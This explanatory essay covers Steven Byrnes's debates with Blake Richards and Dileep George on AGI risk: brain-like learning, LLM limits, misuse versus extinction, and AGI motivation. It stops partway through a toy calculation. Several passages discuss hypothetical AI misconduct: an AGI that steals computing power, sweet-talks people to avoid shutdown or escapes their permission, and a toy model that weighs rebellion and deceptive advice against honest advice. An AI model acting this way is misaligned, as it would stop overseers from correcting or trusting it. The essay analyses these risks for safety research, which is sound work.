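# Steven Byrnes's replies to Blake Richards and Dileep George on the risks of artificial general intelligence

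## The three researchers and the ideas they share

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI), has written long replies to two scientists who study both brains and AI. The first, *Response to Blake Richards* (2022), answers Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University and the Montreal institute Mila. The second, from 2024, answers Dileep George, who was then at Google DeepMind. Both replies concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Byrnes means an AI that can work out how to do new things, building its own tools where it has to, as a capable person can. Richards doubts that the idea is coherent and worries more about people misusing simpler systems. George wants to build AGI and expects people to deal with its problems as they come up. Byrnes expects somebody to build it eventually, thinks nobody yet knows how to give it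 safe motives, and considers human extinction a possible result.

In both posts, Byrnes responds to a podcast interview. Richards spoke to Michaël Trazzi on *The Inside View*, and George spoke to Daniel Faggella on *The Trajectory*. Both men also discussed many other topics and neither was setting out a full defence of his position, so a weak argument in an interview may not be the speaker's best. Byrnes sometimes has to guess at what they would say. For example, he could not recall George ever discussing what would motivate an AGI.

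### Three careers

Byrnes writes in his profile, *Steven Byrnes*, that he is a research fellow at Astera, an institute that funds work on neuroscience and AI, and that he focuses particularly on brain algorithms. His main work is a fifteen-part series, "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", first published in early 2022. In it, he supposes that someone will one day build an AGI with learning and planning algorithms similar to the brain's, and asks how its builders could use it safely.

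Richards studies what brains and artificial neural networks have in common. An artificial network usually learns by backpropagation, which works backwards from the output, layer by layer, to calculate how much each connection contributed to an error, then adjusts the connections to reduce it. Neurons cannot run that procedure as engineers write it, so Richards looks for another process that would have much the same effect in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet.

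Richards is still working on this. In *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026), Roy Henha Eyono, Richards and colleagues trained artificial networks with separate excitatory and inhibitory cells to recognise images under changing brightness. The networks learned no better when the inhibitory cells rescaled only the incoming signals, but performance improved significantly when those cells also rescaled the errors sent backward through the network. Google Research's page *Blake Richards* lists the paper and describes him as a research scientist on the company's Paradigms of Intelligence team. He also works part-time at McGill.

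George has spent his career trying to build working machines based on the brain's principles. In 2005, while a doctoral student at Stanford, he co-founded Numenta with Jeff Hawkins. According to Astera's *Dileep George*, the two developed Hierarchical Temporal Memory there, a theory of how the neocortex learns patterns that unfold in time. In 2010 he left to start Vicarious with D. Scott Phoenix, where he built neuroscience-inspired models of vision, mapping and concept learning. Google's parent company, Alphabet, bought Vicarious in 2022. George recounts in *Dileep George* that the robotics business went to Intrinsic, another Alphabet company, while the research team joined DeepMind. In February 2026 George moved to Astera, Byrnes's institute, as Jed McCaleb announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026).

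### A brain that learns and a brain that steers

Both exchanges use three terms, which a chess program can illustrate. The program's many numerical settings start out random, so at first it plays at random. A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that changes those settings based on each game. A *loss function* measures how wrong the program is, for instance by the gap between the result it predicted and the actual result, and the algorithm changes the settings to shrink that gap. A *reward function* scores what the program does, such as one point for a win and minus one for a defeat.

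Byrnes's own example is AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess. He points out that with a different reward, the same algorithm would learn to play suicide chess, in which players try to lose their pieces, just as well. In the 2022 post he uses "loss function" broadly to include reward, which is the part he cares about because it bears on the goals an AGI would have.

Byrnes applies the same terms to the brain. His "Learning Subsystem" starts with no useful knowledge and acquires it within one lifetime. He includes in it the whole cortex (with the hippocampus), the striatum, the amygdala and the cerebellum. Genes more or less fix the "Steering Subsystem", which is chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The innate drives it supplies, such as treating pain as bad and eating when hungry as good, serve as the reward function. In *Response to Blake Richards* Byrnes puts the Learning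 Subsystem at "well over 90%" of the brain's volume.

The 90% figure depends on the hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch, as well as on the size of the cortex, which anatomists can measure. That hypothesis doesn't follow from the undisputed fact that the cortex changes with experience. Byrnes explains why in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), his account of the revised series. He compares lasting change of this kind, which neuroscientists call plasticity, to a variable in a computer program, noting that a video game keeps track of a player's health and inventory without learning anything in the relevant sense.

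In the same revision he surveys who is on which side, and admits that his survey is a caricature. He expects support from computational neuroscientists in the "connectionist" tradition, such as Randall O'Reilly, who explicitly endorses the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He also counts Hawkins and George as probable supporters. The closest match he has found in print is George Ellis and Mark Solms's *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), which he says got too little attention.

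Byrnes lists most evolutionary psychologists as opponents, among them Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think that evolution built specialised modules into the mind. He also lists Joshua Tenenbaum and others who model thought as a kind of probabilistic programming, and anyone who speaks of "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that the cortex learns but starts life with useful abilities. If these people are right, an engineer who copied the cortex's learning rule would still lack whatever evolution had put there in advance, and brain-like AGI would take more work to build than Byrnes supposes.

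Richards, as Byrnes understands him, also thinks the cortex runs a within-lifetime learning algorithm, and he agrees that an AI could do anything a human brain can. Byrnes and George also share the idea of a *common cortical algorithm*, meaning that the whole cortex runs broadly one learning algorithm, whether a given region handles vision, movement, language or reasoning. Learning from scratch does not imply this, since different regions could learn by different rules. Byrnes says the idea used to surprise people, but they now tend to find it unremarkable because they have seen single learning algorithms handle many kinds of tasks when scaled up.

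### The premise that AGI will not be a language model

Byrnes builds the 2024 post on this common ground. He assumes throughout that AGI will come from something like the common cortical algorithm and will not involve large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots and agents. He doesn't defend this assumption, because he is addressing George, who already accepts it. George wants to find out exactly how the cortical algorithm works, but Byrnes wants somebody to solve the problem of its motives first.

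George had compared LLMs to airships in *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI* (2023). In his analogy, OpenAI and its rivals are the big, successful zeppelin companies of the early twentieth century, while George and a few others are the Wright brothers, whose machine performs far worse today but will later overtake the incumbents. A reader on Numenta's forum summed up the zeppelin approach as scaling up, adding power and not caring much how natural flight works. George opens with 1937, the year the Hindenburg burned and more than thirty years after the invention of heavier-than-air flight. The losing technology can evidently look like the future for a long time, but the analogy is useful only to someone who already knows which technology is the airship.

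One commenter under the 2024 post objected to the confidence of all this. He did not think it unlikely that LLMs would fall short. He thought it unlikely that anyone could know so in advance. Perhaps an LLM trained with 10²⁹ arithmetic operations would be clunky and wasteful, and still just good enough to develop a better design within a year or two. He could think of no argument that ought to rule this out before someone tried it. (An airship, one might add, could not help to design the aeroplane.)

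Byrnes replied that the post was conditional on a future in which AGI does not involve LLMs and human researchers, not LLMs, invent it. He wrote that many alignment researchers who do not expect that future still give it more than a 10% chance, which is enough to make it worth thinking through. He tentatively expected LLMs to level off, without the certainty he heard from George. This is a fair defence, but it means the post gives no reason to believe its premise.

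In 2024 Byrnes said he thought LLMs were the wrong kind of algorithm for founding and running companies unaided, and for innovative science. The claim about science now looks wrong, because by July 2026 LLMs had produced new results in mathematics that anyone would call innovative if a graduate student had found them. Byrnes discussed these results in the comments under *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) (RL is reinforcement learning, or learning from reward). He was thinking mainly of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He also mentioned the Jacobian conjecture, on whether a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. For that result, as he understood it, nobody had released the model's written reasoning, and mathematicians were still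 a bit puzzled about how it had found the answer.

Byrnes had a stronger case about companies, at least in January 2026. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he wrote that LLMs at the time fell "wildly, comically short" of starting a business and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention.

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026), Byrnes also argues that imitation cannot capture the process of learning itself. An LLM's internal settings, or weights, are fixed while it is in use, so anything new it picks up sits in its context window, the text it can take in at one time. A person who spends twenty years in a new career, by contrast, ends up with a changed brain. Byrnes suggests that if a datacenter full of real geniuses were sealed for the equivalent of a hundred years, whoever opened it would find whole new sciences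 and schools of philosophy. He thinks LLMs with fixed weights would produce nothing of the kind. If a network watched an Atari-playing program improve over a million rounds and its engineers then froze its weights, it could continue the imitation only by reproducing, with fixed connections, what the program did by repeatedly changing its own.

In the comments, Byrnes proposed a test. Researchers would train an LLM on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then put linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask questions that go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that the LLM would fail, because each concept in the subject makes sense only through others (nobody understands eigenvectors without matrix multiplication), and the network has only a fixed number of layers in which to work everything out before it produces the next word. One reader objected that an LLM can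 write down its reasoning, such as an explanation of matrices, then read it back and build on it. Byrnes answered that such notes only add to the textbook material, which the model has to read afresh each time. The reader was not persuaded, and added that automating AI research may not require concepts that new. Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes tells readers not to conclude from the post that LLMs can't reach superintelligence, and leaves open whether engineers could add a procedure that keeps updating the weights.

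The July post, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, is about where LLMs get their abilities. After an LLM has learned to imitate text, companies now put it through a kind of RL in which it attempts problems and a computer checks the answers. Byrnes argues that imitation still contributes far more than this RL does. In his invented example, a random network would succeed at a task about once in 10¹⁰⁰ tries, imitation raises that to once in a thousand, and RL raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, imitation supplies log₂(10⁹⁷), or about 322 bits, and RL supplies log₂(900), or about 10.

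The evidence is more mixed. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models without this RL could generally solve the same problems as models with it, given perhaps a thousand tries. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported tasks that models without it failed however often they tried. Byrnes warns that such studies used older, open models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), by Richards and colleagues, loosely fits Byrnes's picture. They observed that this kind of RL tends to compress a model's internal representations along directions that already dominate.

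Bits are an odd measure to use in this argument, though. One reader pointed out that facts about bakeries take up bits too, while habits of reasoning may take few and matter far more. Byrnes broadly agreed. After another reader asked why companies would spend so much on RL if it did so little, he changed a heading about RL's contribution to capabilities to say that RL conveys less "information content".

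The mathematical results could be recombinations of what people already knew. Byrnes suggested something like this in July, when he said that a mathematician with the right background can absorb them quickly, much as one learns a stranger's name, without needing a new way of thinking. The result on unit distances may well be a recombination. But mathematicians had the pieces for years and did not put them together, and a great deal of admired human science consists of combining known ideas. The premise, as Byrnes worded it in 2024, was too strong.

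Byrnes can still defend the claim that LLMs won't build a new field from nothing over many years. In a July comment he said LLMs can't do this kind of figuring things out, "not now and not ever", but admitted that he finds the idea hard to turn into predictions. It is awkward to be so certain about something so hard to test, and the linear algebra experiment would help his case more than another argument. The other half of the premise, that people rather than LLMs will invent the successor, looks even weaker. A model that can find new results in mathematics might well help to find a better learning algorithm, which is roughly what the 2024 commenter had in mind. In January 2026 Byrnes estimated that superintelligent brain-like AGI was 5 to 25 years away, but added that it might take longer or come sooner.

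## 2022 to 2023: Richards on general AI and present harms

Richards gave Trazzi two main reasons for not being very worried about AGI, one about specialisation and the other about misuse. Byrnes addresses both in the 2022 post.

### A theorem about all possible tasks

Richards began with the no-free-lunch theorem, associated with the mathematicians David Wolpert and William Macready. All learning algorithms do equally well when averaged over every possible task, so an algorithm's gains on some tasks are offset by losses on others. Richards concluded that AGI provably cannot exist if it means an AI that is good at literally anything.

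A small example shows why the theorem holds. Someone heats an unfamiliar substance to three rising temperatures and, at each one, writes 0 if it is still solid and 1 if it has melted. There are 2³ = 8 possible records, from 000 to 111. Suppose all eight are equally likely, and a learner must guess the third result from the first two. If the first two are 0 and 1, the record must be 010 or 011, and either guess is right for one of them. The same is true of any other pair of results. So a learner that always repeats the second result is right for four of the eight records, and so is a learner that always guesses the opposite.

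Now suppose that whatever has melted stays melted as it gets hotter. Only 000, 001, 011 and 111 are left. Repeating the last label is now right in three worlds out of four, and picking the opposite is right in one. The first learner is no cleverer than before, but its habit happens to fit the world's pattern.

Byrnes gives the general version in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* (2022), where he imagines choosing a function's output for each input by secretly rolling a die. Seeing earlier rolls doesn't help anyone predict the next one. He thinks the theorem has "basically nothing to do with AGI", because inventing a technology or carrying out a plan is nothing like guessing die rolls. He notes that the theorem doesn't rule out even a worldwide research system in which everybody thinks 1,000 times faster and can copy themselves at will.

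Byrnes wrote this explainer for his reply to Richards and then cut it, because Richards was making a different argument. Richards had said that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI to do. For the tasks people care about, he had only an intuition. He said designers must decide at some point which kinds of tasks a system will be suited to. That range could be as broad as a human's, and perhaps somewhat broader, but he did not expect one system ever to predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, develop new materials and also chat with you about your grandmother's latest visit. He expected one AI for scientific discovery, another for robotics and another for conversation.

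Richards drew his evidence from transfer, meaning how much training on some tasks helps with others. He said that language models transferred impressively to other language tasks, but that nobody had convincingly shown transfer to arbitrary tasks. He cited Gato, a single network that DeepMind had trained on a wide mixture of tasks, including video games and robot control. He interpreted DeepMind's data as showing that training within a domain still gave better transfer than training across all the tasks.

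This is weak evidence. If the number of training examples is fixed, relevant examples will nearly always help more than irrelevant ones, even for a system that has made much progress toward generality. The important question was whether broad training would keep helping as systems grew, and a single model from 2022 could hardly settle that.

Richards used the same reasoning against the idea of a runaway "singularity", in which AIs build ever better AIs. He argued that an AI that is very good at writing AI code might not be good at much else. He allowed that it might produce another AI that is good at something different, but if it produced a better coder, the only gain would be in coding.

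### Two pictures of an AI

Byrnes suspects that when Richards says "as general as a human," he is picturing a fancier version of GPT or of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes contrasts two kinds of AI. The first is machine learning as of 2022, in which a trained model does the kind of task its engineers trained it for. The second is an AI that can't predict protein shapes, so it downloads AlphaFold or, if AlphaFold doesn't exist, reads papers and textbooks and works on inventing it. If asked for a better solar cell, this AI might work out that it needs more computing power and has no money to rent any, and then consider stealing some.

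Byrnes uses "AGI" for the kind of system described in the right-hand column. He means "general" as in "in general, Boston has nice weather", not as in a general proof, which has no exceptions. He doesn't claim a sharp line between the columns. He would accept another word, but he insists on having one because people need to be able to discuss what happens when such systems arrive.

Byrnes then inserts the words "building a system for" before each task on Richards's list. Richards's doubt would now apply to an AI that can build a system for folding proteins and another for managing traffic, rather than an AI that does both jobs itself. Although the jobs have almost nothing in common, working out what kind of system would do each one, and then building it, is much the same activity every time, as any successful company founder could confirm.

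Byrnes imagines the mathematician John von Neumann as a young man, with the relevant scientific literature, a computing cluster and thirty years. He asks whether von Neumann could build a first-rate system for folding proteins, a robot traffic guard if he also had a robotics lab and money for technicians, or a factory for new materials if he had a lot of money for land and staff. Byrnes answers "maybe" each time, and adds that an AI could run whatever calculations von Neumann's brain was running.

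On this view, Richards concedes much of Byrnes's point with his remark about the coding AI, because an AI that writes other AIs to do what it can't do itself is very nearly what Byrnes describes in his right-hand column.

Still, three possibilities make a weak argument, and a lone genius is a poor model of how such things get built. The 2021 paper that introduced AlphaFold has thirty-four authors, who could draw on protein structures that other scientists had spent decades collecting. Byrnes's argument is stronger once he drops the human limits, which he does in four ways.

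Byrnes argues that an AGI could copy itself, so that one copy hires employees while another looks for a plot of land. It could assemble a team: an AGI that resembled von Neumann but was hopeless at advertising could train another to resemble the advertising man David Ogilvy. It could also think faster and better. A brain can hold only part of a complicated idea in mind at once, so it works through the rest in pieces and misses connections. Byrnes presumes that people will eventually run a cortex-like algorithm at 100 times the scale. He regards the claim that an AGI could think better as more speculative, and says that his conclusion stands without it.

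He does a short sum for speed. Chips are 10,000,000 times faster than the brain, but the brain makes up for its slowness by doing a vast number of things at once. Suppose that engineers are 100,000 times worse at spreading the work out like that:

10,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 100

The AGI would still think 100 times faster than von Neumann. The figure of 100,000 was chosen to look generous, and nobody has measured it. If the true figure were 10,000,000, the speed advantage would disappear. Higher speed would also shorten only the thinking. At 100 times the speed, von Neumann would get through thirty years of thought in under four months, but his cell cultures would grow and his concrete would set at the usual pace. For physical experiments, the copies help more than the speed does, since they can run many at once.

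### Whether a team of specialists is one system

Richards anticipated the point about teams. He said that society as a whole is good at both art and science because some people specialise in one and some in the other, and that AI could in principle work the same way, but he asked to what extent you would call that an AGI. Byrnes replies that he "absolutely 100%" would. He thinks a single future AGI could do the work of every university and research laboratory on earth at once, which seems to him general enough.

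Byrnes and Richards largely agree about what could exist and differ over what to call it, but some of their disagreement is substantive. A society that lacks a specialist has to wait twenty years for one to grow up and qualify, while Byrnes's AGI creates one when it needs one. Society also has no one in charge. Byrnes's AGI has a goal and brings in whatever help that goal requires, whereas a collection of specialist AIs could be just as capable without sharing a goal. This difference matters a great deal for safety.

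The dispute continued in 2026, when Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argued in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even people do not have general intelligence. Their co-authors include Yann LeCun, the AI researcher whose view of AGI Richards had said he shared. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that beats him is not particularly hard to write. In their view, people who call human intelligence general are also judging ability by human standards, and so make the same mistake on a larger scale.

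Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Byrnes makes the same distinction when he contrasts Boston's weather with the general proof. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that a brain with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. That is true, but the fraction includes walking on the moon and building nuclear weapons, and Byrnes's definition doesn't require more than that.

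Their better argument is that resources are limited. A system that spreads its capacity over unrelated tasks should do worse at each than a specialist of the same size, and training a model on several tasks together can make it worse at some of them, which is called negative transfer. So they don't want one AI to both predict how proteins fold and do the laundry. They make an exception for a system that specialises internally by routing each task to a dedicated part of itself, and they are happy for engineers to combine specialists into larger systems.

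In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", an AI that can learn to outdo people at anything people can do, and can also learn to do useful things that people can't. They would measure it by how quickly it picks up new skills. Such an AI could learn to found companies, design other AIs and consider stealing computing power, so the new term still covers nearly everything that worries Byrnes.

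### How the two positions look in 2026

Richards expected separate AI systems for science, movement and conversation. Read literally, that forecast has done badly. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a decades-old problem by finding a deterministic linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network using links with the smallest total weight. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that they credited the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested the same model on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid robot, and reported success in 61 of 100 episodes in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). The model can also chat about everyday subjects such as family.

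Astra's results don't refute a more modest version of Richards's view, that a specialist system usually does best at its own speciality. Thirty-nine failures in a hundred would be a lot for a machine on a factory floor, and a controller built for the job might well do better. But for specialisation to be a reason to worry less, Richards needed the stronger claim that no single system would cover the whole range of tasks.

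ARC-AGI-3 is a test closer to Byrnes's idea of AGI. It places an AI in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, and the AI must work out the goal. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model, scored 62.7% under the standard set-up. It scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning between requests, suggesting that much of the shortfall came from a lack of memory rather than ability.

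AGI Society collected such results because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same. Neither defined AGI or gave a test for it. Some academics agree. Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, reported on a *Nature* commentary in which Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argue that generally intelligent machines already exist by reasonable standards.

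Byrnes sets a higher bar for general AI. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), a short FAQ, he wrote that ChatGPT was "definitely not" a right-column system and that no such system yet existed. In a July 2026 post, *What do I mean by "Artificial General Intelligence"?*, he argued that many copies of one brain design, barely changed since the African savannah, built the whole global economy, and that nobody has to breed a new human subspecies for each new kind of job.

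This is a demanding standard, and the LessWrong post *if your agi definition excludes most humans it sucks* makes the usual complaint in its title. The complaint has some force against the von Neumann example, since most people would not invent AlphaFold even with thirty years and a computing cluster. Byrnes can fairly reply that the danger depends on the most capable systems anyone builds and has little to do with typical human ability.

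Byrnes was less far-sighted about tools. A reader of the 2022 post thought that a bigger GPT with more training in tool use might just "squeak over the threshold" of being general. Byrnes replied that he expected future language models to be moderately useful, as computers and Zoom are. The reader's guess has aged better, since agents can already install and run other people's software, which is the first half of what Byrnes asked for in his AlphaFold example. The spanning-tree result is at least a start on the second half, invention.

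Richards had also told Trazzi that he would change his mind about whether scale was enough if systems grew, without changes to their architecture or to the way people feed them data, until nobody could find "weird silly behaviors" however hard they tried. The systems still fail in odd ways, and their makers have changed the training a good deal, so he can say that scale was never literally all it took. But this is a poor test of danger, because an AI could do research faster than any laboratory, or break into a power station, and still occasionally make a mistake that no child would make.

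### Misuse, accidents and finite attention

Richards told Trazzi that he feared people using AI for bad purposes far more than AI "doing its own bad thing". He also feared systems that reflect and amplify society's faults. On Twitter he called it "kinda funny" to worry about future superintelligence when "dumb AI" already had so much power over people's lives. He suspected that half the appeal of the worry, especially for technology people, was that it let them avoid hard questions about the present.

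Byrnes agrees with Richards about misuse, surveillance and inequality, but rejects the inference that present harms are a reason not to worry about future superintelligence. He says that if a lecturer asked why anyone should worry about future sea-level rise when people are dying of heart disease right now, the audience would think the lecturer was nuts, yet audiences nod solemnly at the same argument about superintelligence and today's AI. Each problem might or might not be serious, and one has to examine each to find out. If anything, Byrnes expects that each is more likely to be serious if the other is, because they share causes. For instance, nobody can easily inspect what a large trained model is doing, which makes both social media algorithms and a future AGI harder to control.

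The comparison works against Richards's first tweet, but not against another argument he made in the same exchange. He wrote that superintelligence this century is so unlikely, and irresponsible use of simple AI so likely, that the latter is much more worrying. That is a reasonable form of argument, and whether it succeeds depends on the probabilities.

Byrnes admits in a footnote that he was "a bit glib" and that tradeoffs between causes do exist. Someone who gives all their charitable money to fighting climate change has none left for heart disease, and a career spent preventing nuclear war can't also be spent preventing pandemics. Choosing between causes on principle requires estimating how much good each option would do. He gives a hypothetical example in which AGI accidents have a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people within twenty years, while simple AI is certain to worsen inequality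 and erode democratic norms within one year. The expected toll of the accidents is 0.1 × 8 billion = 800 million deaths. He wonders whether the nearer harm feels more urgent only because people are bad at feeling the difference between large numbers.

Byrnes then imagines Richards answering that the 10% is bonkers and the real chance is "1-in-a-gazillion". Byrnes is delighted with this answer because it would be the crux of their disagreement, and it has nothing to do with misuse. He says the 10% was only an example, though his own best guess is much higher. If the chance were one in a million, the expected toll would fall from 800 million to 8,000, and many present harms would deserve to come first.

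In 2023 Richards set out his view more fully in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, written with Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They were replying to the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, which had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They grant that extinction by a rogue superintelligence is possible, but think it very unlikely, partly because AI depends on human industry to keep it running. They object to ranking this risk among the world's highest priorities, but they don't want research on it to stop, and they welcome work on giving AI a sense of ethics or on detecting manipulation.

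Richards and his coauthors argue that we can't worry about everything because institutions have limited attention as well as limited money. A government passes only so many laws a year, academics can think about only so many risks, and people take cues from one another about what deserves notice. A large asteroid could kill us all too, they point out, but we spend relatively little on that risk because a strike is improbable and other problems are pressing.

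This argument is stronger than the tweets, and it exposes a weakness in Byrnes's comparison. Cardiologists and coastal engineers work separately and on different budgets, but largely the same people would write the rules for superintelligence and facial recognition. Those rules can also conflict, whereas building sea walls doesn't make heart disease worse. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the open release of AI models, which make sense if the fear is an AI beyond human control, but may get in the way of making AI more transparent or preventing monopolies.

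They go further and write that giving priority to extinction may impair work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". It's hard to see why the converse would be false, since if attention is finite, a committee that spends its year on biased hiring software has less time for rogue AGI. The asymmetry holds only if extinction is too unlikely for the neglect to matter, or if work on present harms would also prevent extinction. They seem to believe some of each, since they end by suggesting that attention to the probable may well prevent the improbable. But then their argument again depends on how probable extinction is, rather than on finite attention. They also don't measure how much attention the talk of extinction has taken from anything else.

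They also compare the case for priority to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite penalty outweighs any probability, however small. The comparison fits anyone who calls extinction infinitely bad and then declines to discuss the odds, but not Byrnes, who multiplies a finite number of deaths by a probability that he thinks is high. He may be badly wrong about the probability, but that would be a different mistake from relying on an infinite penalty.

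In September 2023 Byrnes wrote another post on the subject, whose title states his view, *"X distracts from Y" as a thinly-disguised fight over group status / politics*. There was certainly a fight, which Richards and colleagues describe as a growing split between researchers in "AI ethics" and "AI safety". They remark that leaders in AI ethics were conspicuously missing from the statement on extinction, and they regret the split and blame both camps for it. But explaining why people say that one problem distracts from another can't show that they are wrong, just as Richards's suspicion about technology people can't show that superintelligence is harmless.

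The probability depends a good deal on what an AGI would be trying to do, and Byrnes ends the 2022 post by asking Richards which loss functions would give an AGI safe aims.

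## 2022 to 2024: where an AGI's goals would come from

Richards thought that AI would always reflect people's own evils. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes asks him to suppose that his own research succeeds, and neuroscientists understand the brain's learning algorithms well enough for engineers to build a machine with all the important tricks. Byrnes thinks that little would then stop somebody from building AGI, and that the AGI need not reflect people at all. It would have human inclinations such as friendship, laziness and tribal loyalty only if its builders also gave it human-like loss functions.

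The AlphaZero example illustrates this. The program learns either chess or suicide chess, depending on its reward, so someone could understand the learning procedure perfectly and still not know which game it would end up playing. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would be the same. Its builders could replace evolved drives such as hunger and pain with anything they liked, but they would have no scientific theory for choosing replacements that produce the behaviour they wanted.

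### Three questions for Richards

Byrnes asks Richards three questions, each easier than the last. The first is which loss functions would produce an AGI that tries to bring about peace, justice, fun and human flourishing. The second is which would produce one that is definitely not trying to exterminate humanity. Nobody knows the answer to either, although the second requirement is much weaker. The third is which loss functions give people their social instincts, such as friendship, envy, the wish for status and a sense of justice.

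Byrnes expects the question about people to be the most tractable, since working examples are everywhere. With an answer, builders would know how to make an AGI with roughly human moral intuitions. Given how people behave, he doesn't find this very reassuring, but he thinks it might be a start. He presumes that the instincts are innate because they appear in every culture. That isn't a safe inference by itself, since cooking also appears in every culture and has to be learned.

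One commenter thought these were the wrong questions. The commenter argued that whether a system is dangerous depends much more on its architecture than on its loss function, and that probably no loss function would stay safe if an AI pursued it without limit. Byrnes agreed that "trick question, there is no such loss function" might be the right answer, though he would say "maybe" rather than "probably". He also wondered whether a much cleverer person with ordinary instincts and an ordinary upbringing would come to want everyone dead. He doubted it, but said he mainly didn't know.

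On architecture, Byrnes said he cared whether a network had a world-model (a part that predicts what will happen) and a separate part that learns from reward, but not whether it had 96 layers or 112. Each of those parts comes with its own loss function, so he didn't see thinking about architecture as an alternative to thinking about loss functions.

The commenter then said that, given any reward function, he could design an agent that would earn a great deal of that reward and destroy the world. Byrnes agreed that nobody can predict what an agent will do from its reward function alone, but his questions had also specified learning algorithms like the brain's. The commenter also claimed that some architectures would be useful with the right reward and would never destroy the world, whatever the reward. Byrnes replied that this is trivially true of very weak agents, and that an AGI with such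 an architecture would completely solve the safety problem, a solution he would like to see.

Byrnes has the stronger argument in this exchange, but it relies on specifying the architecture in advance. If the right reward depends on how the learner works, somebody has to know a fair amount about the learner to choose it, and this creates a problem for what he later tells George.

### Seven replies George might give

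In 2024 Byrnes raised the same problem with George. He had never seen George discuss it, but he presumed that George disagreed with him, since otherwise George would be working on something else. He guessed at seven possible reasons for the disagreement, most of which he took from other people.

George might say that designers should leave motivation out. Jeff Hawkins, his former colleague, takes a similar position in his book *A Thousand Brains*, where he compares intelligence to a map. A map can show the way to the harbour without wanting to go there, and designers would have to add wants deliberately. Byrnes answers that people will want AGI to invent new sciences and to design and build factories, which takes planning and trial and error. He thinks that an AI can do such things only by wanting to do them, and concludes that somebody will work out how to add the wants.

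Or George might think that good motives arise by themselves. Hawkins sometimes writes as if curiosity and generosity came from the "new brain", the neocortex, and the desire for wealth, sex and dominance came from the "old brain" beneath it, which engineers needn't copy. Byrnes replies with the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games by planning ahead. If its programmers always set the reward to zero, no plan is better than any other, so MuZero will act at random forever and won't develop a kind motive, such as wanting to help the ghosts in Pac-Man.

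Byrnes calls the MuZero example silly, and it proves less than he needs. It shows that motives must come from somewhere, but it doesn't rule out that an AI rewarded only for learning new things would grow fond of the people it learns from. His evidence from rodents is better. Researchers have found small groups of cells in the hypothalamus that are central to aggression, and others central to nurturing young or to wanting company after long isolation. If people are similar, as Byrnes expects, an engineer who left out the old brain would leave out kindness as well as aggression.

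A third possibility is that an AGI would resist a shutdown only if somebody deliberately made it do so. Byrnes often hears this from Hawkins, LeCun and Pinker. The idea is appealing because evolution gave animals a fear of death, and engineers don't have to give machines one. Byrnes's answer is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that many different goals give an agent reason to seek power and to stay switched on. He uses curiosity as an example because it sounds benign. A curious AI might realise that people could one day fail to give it enough interesting things to do. Even though nobody had programmed it to want power, it would then have a reason to sweet-talk them or, better, to get into a position where it no longer needed their permission.

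In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes explains that this argument applies only to an AGI with preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months ahead or more, because seeking power takes time to pay off. He expects an AGI with no such preferences to accomplish little and lose out to a less cautious company's product. But he doesn't think a powerful AGI must care only about future results, since people also care about things like being honest now and still built science and a world economy.

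He also explains why today's RL researchers rarely run into this trouble. When a program misbehaves, they turn it off, change the reward or the training, and try again. That stops working once the program can anticipate being stopped and plan around it, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch.

An AI's aversion to risk might weaken the argument further. A reader commenting on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), Byrnes's long account of his own research, argued that a sufficiently cautious AI would prefer a small, reliable payment to a gamble on taking over the world. The reader drew on a report by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley.

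Byrnes tested the idea on an AI whose owners want advice on stopping somebody else's rogue AI. In his toy example it has three options:

- It can rebel, with a 50% chance of ruling the universe and a 50% chance of getting nothing before the rogue AI crushes it.
- It can offer a plan that sounds good and won't work, and be sure of $500 before the rogue AI crushes it.
- It can give honest advice, which its owners accept with probability X. If they accept, it gets $500 and survives. If they don't, it gets nothing and the rogue AI crushes it.

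Let U be the value the AI places on ruling the universe and V the value it places on surviving with $500, and count the worst outcome as zero. It prefers honesty to rebellion only if

X × V > 0.5 × U

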